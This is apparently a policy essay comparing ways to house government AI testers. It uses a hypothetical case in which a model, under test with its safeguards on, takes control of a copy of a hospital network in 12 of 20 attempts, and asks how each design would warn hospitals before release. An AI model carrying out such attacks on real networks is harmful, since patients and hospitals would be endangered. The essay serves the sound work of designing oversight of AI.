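ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, has published two undated briefs titled *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, one American and one British. The American version would create an independent commission outside the Commerce Department. It would have members from both parties and might charge fees to the companies it regulates. Developers would need a licence to train a model with more than 10^25 calculations, and an expert board could order them to shut a model down. Data centres would need a licence if they could perform more than 10^17 calculations a second. That threshold is so low that a centre just above it, running at full speed, would take about 10^8 seconds, or more than three years, to reach the training threshold. Many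 licences would therefore go to operators who could not realistically train a frontier model. The British version would give AISI similar powers but leave it under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also promoted AI. That department no longer exists. Neither brief gives a cost. Both proposals would also forbid AI that surpasses people at general tasks, which would settle in law some of the questions that analysts are supposed to investigate.

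ControlAI's American plan is the only one of these that would move the analysts out of a department that promotes AI, though ControlAI concedes in a footnote that Congress might prefer to leave them there. The Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI would strengthen the existing unit, CAISI. So would *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, funded by the charity Founders Pledge. The report would make CAISI the government's lead agency on AI risks and have officials plan compulsory tests in case voluntary ones proved inadequate.

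None of the plans would create a separate body solely for analysis. Such a body might meet less resistance than ControlAI's commission because it would not make rules. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, the White House told Congress earlier in 2026 not to create any new federal body to make rules for AI.

### A dangerous model and a $2 billion contract

Suppose a developer signs a five-year, $2 billion contract to supply its next model to every tax office in a large country. The business minister negotiated the deal and the prime minister announced it. A week later, government testers receive the model for 30 days. By day 20, they have run 20 tests in which they tell the model, with its safeguards on, to attack a copy of a hospital network. It has taken control of the network in 12 of them. Hospitals would need 60 days from the first warning to close the security gaps it used. The developer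 plans to release the model on day 30, and the tax offices will start using it the same day.

Twelve successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 36% and 81%. An official who wants the model released can therefore soften the finding without lying, by writing that the model may fail 64% of the time. An official who fears the release can instead cite the possible 81% success rate.

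Delay also matters, even if the warning's wording is unchanged. If the hospitals receive the warning on day 21, they finish their repairs on day 81, which is 51 days after the release. A warning on day 35 leaves them exposed for 65 days.

The table compares five designs on the assumption that the testers are equally skilled and that everyone obeys the law. The separate body in the table can demand access to models and publish its findings, but cannot stop a release.

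| Design | Who grants access | Who can alter the finding | Who reads it | Who must answer | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute in a promoting ministry | The developer, by agreement | The business minister and her officials | The minister, and the public if she agrees | Nobody | The report comes out after the release |
| Unit in the head of government's office | The developer, under political pressure | The prime minister's staff | The prime minister, within a day | Nobody | The prime minister has already praised the deal |
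| Security agency | The developer, by agreement | The agency's leaders | Officials with clearances and a few large hospitals | Nobody in public | Small hospitals hear nothing |
| Statutory separate body | The developer, because the law requires it | Only the body's own analysts | Ministers, legislators and the public | The business minister and the developer, by a deadline | The minister can refuse to act |
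| Legislative office | The developer, if it chooses or a committee compels it | The legislators who oversee the office | Legislators, then the public | The minister, if a committee summons her | Testing starts too late |

### The ministry and the prime minister's office

In the ministry, the finding goes to the minister who negotiated the contract. She can delay it without suppressing it. Her officials can ask for more tests, which is reasonable when the range is so wide, and the report is then not ready until day 35. A minister can also influence the terms of access. When CAISI renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, the new versions reflected the commerce secretary's directives, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

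Departments that promote industry sometimes publish awkward results. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025), which argues for a permanent testing institute within NIST, notes that NIST has tested facial recognition programs since 2017. Developers submit them voluntarily, and NIST ranks them by how accurately they identify people of different sexes, ages and races. This routine makes it hard to treat one company differently without anyone noticing. A fixed publication date would give an AI institute some of the same protection.

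The Federation of American Scientists' plan would solve the delivery problem, because the director could take the finding straight to the head of government on day 21. But the director would still work in the minister's department.

OpenAI's plan would give the testers a legal right to access the model, but the developer could release it on day 30 whatever they found. The developer would also publish the findings and its response. The tax offices could probably use the model too, because the plan would bar agencies from using unevaluated frontier systems, and this one has been evaluated, though it did badly.

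*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) is a critique that borrows its title from OpenAI. Khan, who works for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objects to letting developers go ahead when tests run late, because the safeguard would then be weakest when the testers were busiest. She suggests a limited extension as one alternative. She also argues that holding a company liable for severe harm cannot undo a catastrophe.

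A unit in the prime minister's office is the fastest of the five. The prime minister can read the finding on day 21, call the developer and have the health minister warn hospitals that afternoon. But he has a stake in the result because he announced the contract on television, and the analysts have nobody above him to appeal to. SCSP's idea of neutral ground works when two departments disagree and the leader has no such stake. Voters elected him to make such choices, and he may decide that the savings in the tax offices justify the risk, but voters may never learn what he knew when he decided.

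### The security agency

A security agency can warn the largest hospitals privately on day 21. Small clinics may hear nothing, and the tax authority may hear only that the agency has "concerns". In October, the Federation of American Scientists pointed out that Trump's executive order of June 2026 contains no public criteria for choosing the trusted partners that get early access to a model. A hospital therefore cannot find out how to qualify.

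CNN reported that some officials wanted the NSA to take over model testing. Others replied that only CAISI had the right staff and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate the work. ControlAI also advises against a defence or intelligence host, because laws on how those agencies deal with Americans would make it hard for them to work with American companies. A defence agency would also have the same conflict of interest as the business minister if the $2 billion contract were with the armed forces instead of the tax authority.

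### The separate body

The separate body sends its finding to ministers and legislators on day 20, warns the hospitals the next day and publishes a version that omits the method of attack. It marks the finding as urgent, so the minister and the developer have to reply by day 30. The minister may still answer that the benefits justify the risk, and the release then goes ahead with her reasons on record. A legislature could give a ministry's institute the same right of access and deadlines, but the institute's director would still work for the minister who made the deal.

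Separation could isolate the analysts from the officials who make decisions and from those who hold secret intelligence. After the British reorganisation of July 2026, Grace Carter of the software company Elastic asked in SC Media UK whether AI and cyber policy could stay coordinated in different parts of government, since AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre have to work closely. A separate body would make coordination harder, so it would need a few staff on loan from the cyber agency and a right to brief the prime minister, like the one the Federation of American Scientists proposes for the director of its proposed body. Some isolation would help, because testers who know nothing about the contract cannot be influenced by it.

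Creating a second government testing team while keeping the old one would cause serious duplication. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States, few enough for a single government team to test. Transferring the existing testers to the new body would be better than having two teams compete for the same scarce recruits. The companies' own oversight is no substitute for a government body. The companies that signed the White House Accord want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). But the committee's job is to check whether companies keep their promises, and hospitals cannot count on it for warnings.

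The Federation of American Scientists estimates that support work such as law, procurement and managing computers would take up 15–20% of the centre's staff. If support took the same share of the budget, and a separate body had to spend twice as much on it because it could not share Commerce's services, the running cost would rise from $67–155 million to about $77–186 million a year. This is only a guess, and it excludes the months of disruption that a move causes. Giving the money to CAISI, the existing unit, would avoid the disruption, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* doubts that money alone would give it enough authority, because no law sets out its responsibilities.

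Excessive caution is still a danger, since the body's staff might give newspapers the 81% figure and leave out the 36%. The body should therefore publish the whole range, alongside the business ministry's estimate of what a delay would cost. The danger is greatest in ControlAI's design, where one regulator would test models, license them and order shutdowns.

ARI would divide the work among more people. Examiners would report an imminent danger, a senior official would order the halt, and a court would extend it only on substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. An order on day 29 would lapse on day 32 unless the government had gone to court by then. A judge might not accept 12 successful attacks on a copy of a hospital network as enough evidence. If the Commerce Department ran the scheme, the official ordering the halt might also have negotiated the contract.

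The analysts are unelected, so it matters that they cannot block the release and that the legislature can change the law governing them. ARI's scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. The Federation of American Scientists proposes authorising its centre for five years at first, with a review by the Government Accountability Office after three. Such dates let legislators correct a body that exaggerates risks, but legislators could also let a body lapse because they dislike its findings.

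In this case the separate body does best, mainly because the finding would embarrass both the minister and the prime minister. If there were no contract and the developer were already withholding the model, as Anthropic was with Claude Mythos Preview, an institute in the ministry would probably do as well for less money.

### The legislative office

Neither the minister nor the prime minister can edit a report by the legislature's analysts. But the developer has little reason to give the analysts an unreleased model, and a committee could easily need more than 30 days to compel the developer to do so, so the analysts would probably have to start testing after the release. In a parliamentary system, the governing party may also have the votes to block an inquiry.

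The office would be more useful for checking another body's work, for example by asking why the hospitals had to wait. Egan and colleagues propose a cheaper option, a group of officials from several agencies that would report regularly to Congress on AI risks. But those officials would work for the president, so legislators would still depend on the executive's account.

### A small country without a frontier developer

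A country of five million people with no frontier developer has no domestic AI company to protect, but its government may still have bought the model for its tax offices or want the model's maker to build a data centre there. It cannot delay a worldwide release, and a foreign company has little reason to give it early access. The centre proposed by the Federation of American Scientists would cost at least $67 million a year to run, which is about $13 per person in the small country and 20 cents in the United States.

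The small country therefore has to get most of its evidence from other governments. Its hospitals can receive a warning on day 21 only if the government that tested the model shares the finding and allows the small country to pass it on. The two governments should agree on this before any emergency, because a finding that the small country must keep secret does not protect its hospitals. If the country belongs to the EU, it can also ask the AI Office, which has the legal power to demand access to models.

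Half a dozen analysts could still do useful work that larger countries are unlikely to do. They could test whether a model's safeguards work in the national language, and whether an attack that succeeded abroad also works on the software local hospitals use. They would not have to ask the developer before testing a model whose weights are public.

A separate body makes little sense for six analysts, who would spend much of their time on payroll and procurement. The national cybersecurity agency is probably a better host, because the country will mostly use their findings to warn organisations and repair systems. A law should protect the analysts from control by any ministry that buys AI and let them publish findings that are not secret. This arrangement would do little about harms such as emotional reliance on chatbots, so a consumer protection authority would have to cover those.

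The government has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract. It can require the developer to share foreign test results and to let the tax offices suspend the model after a serious finding. A company may refuse these terms to a country of five million people, but several small countries buying together would be harder to refuse.
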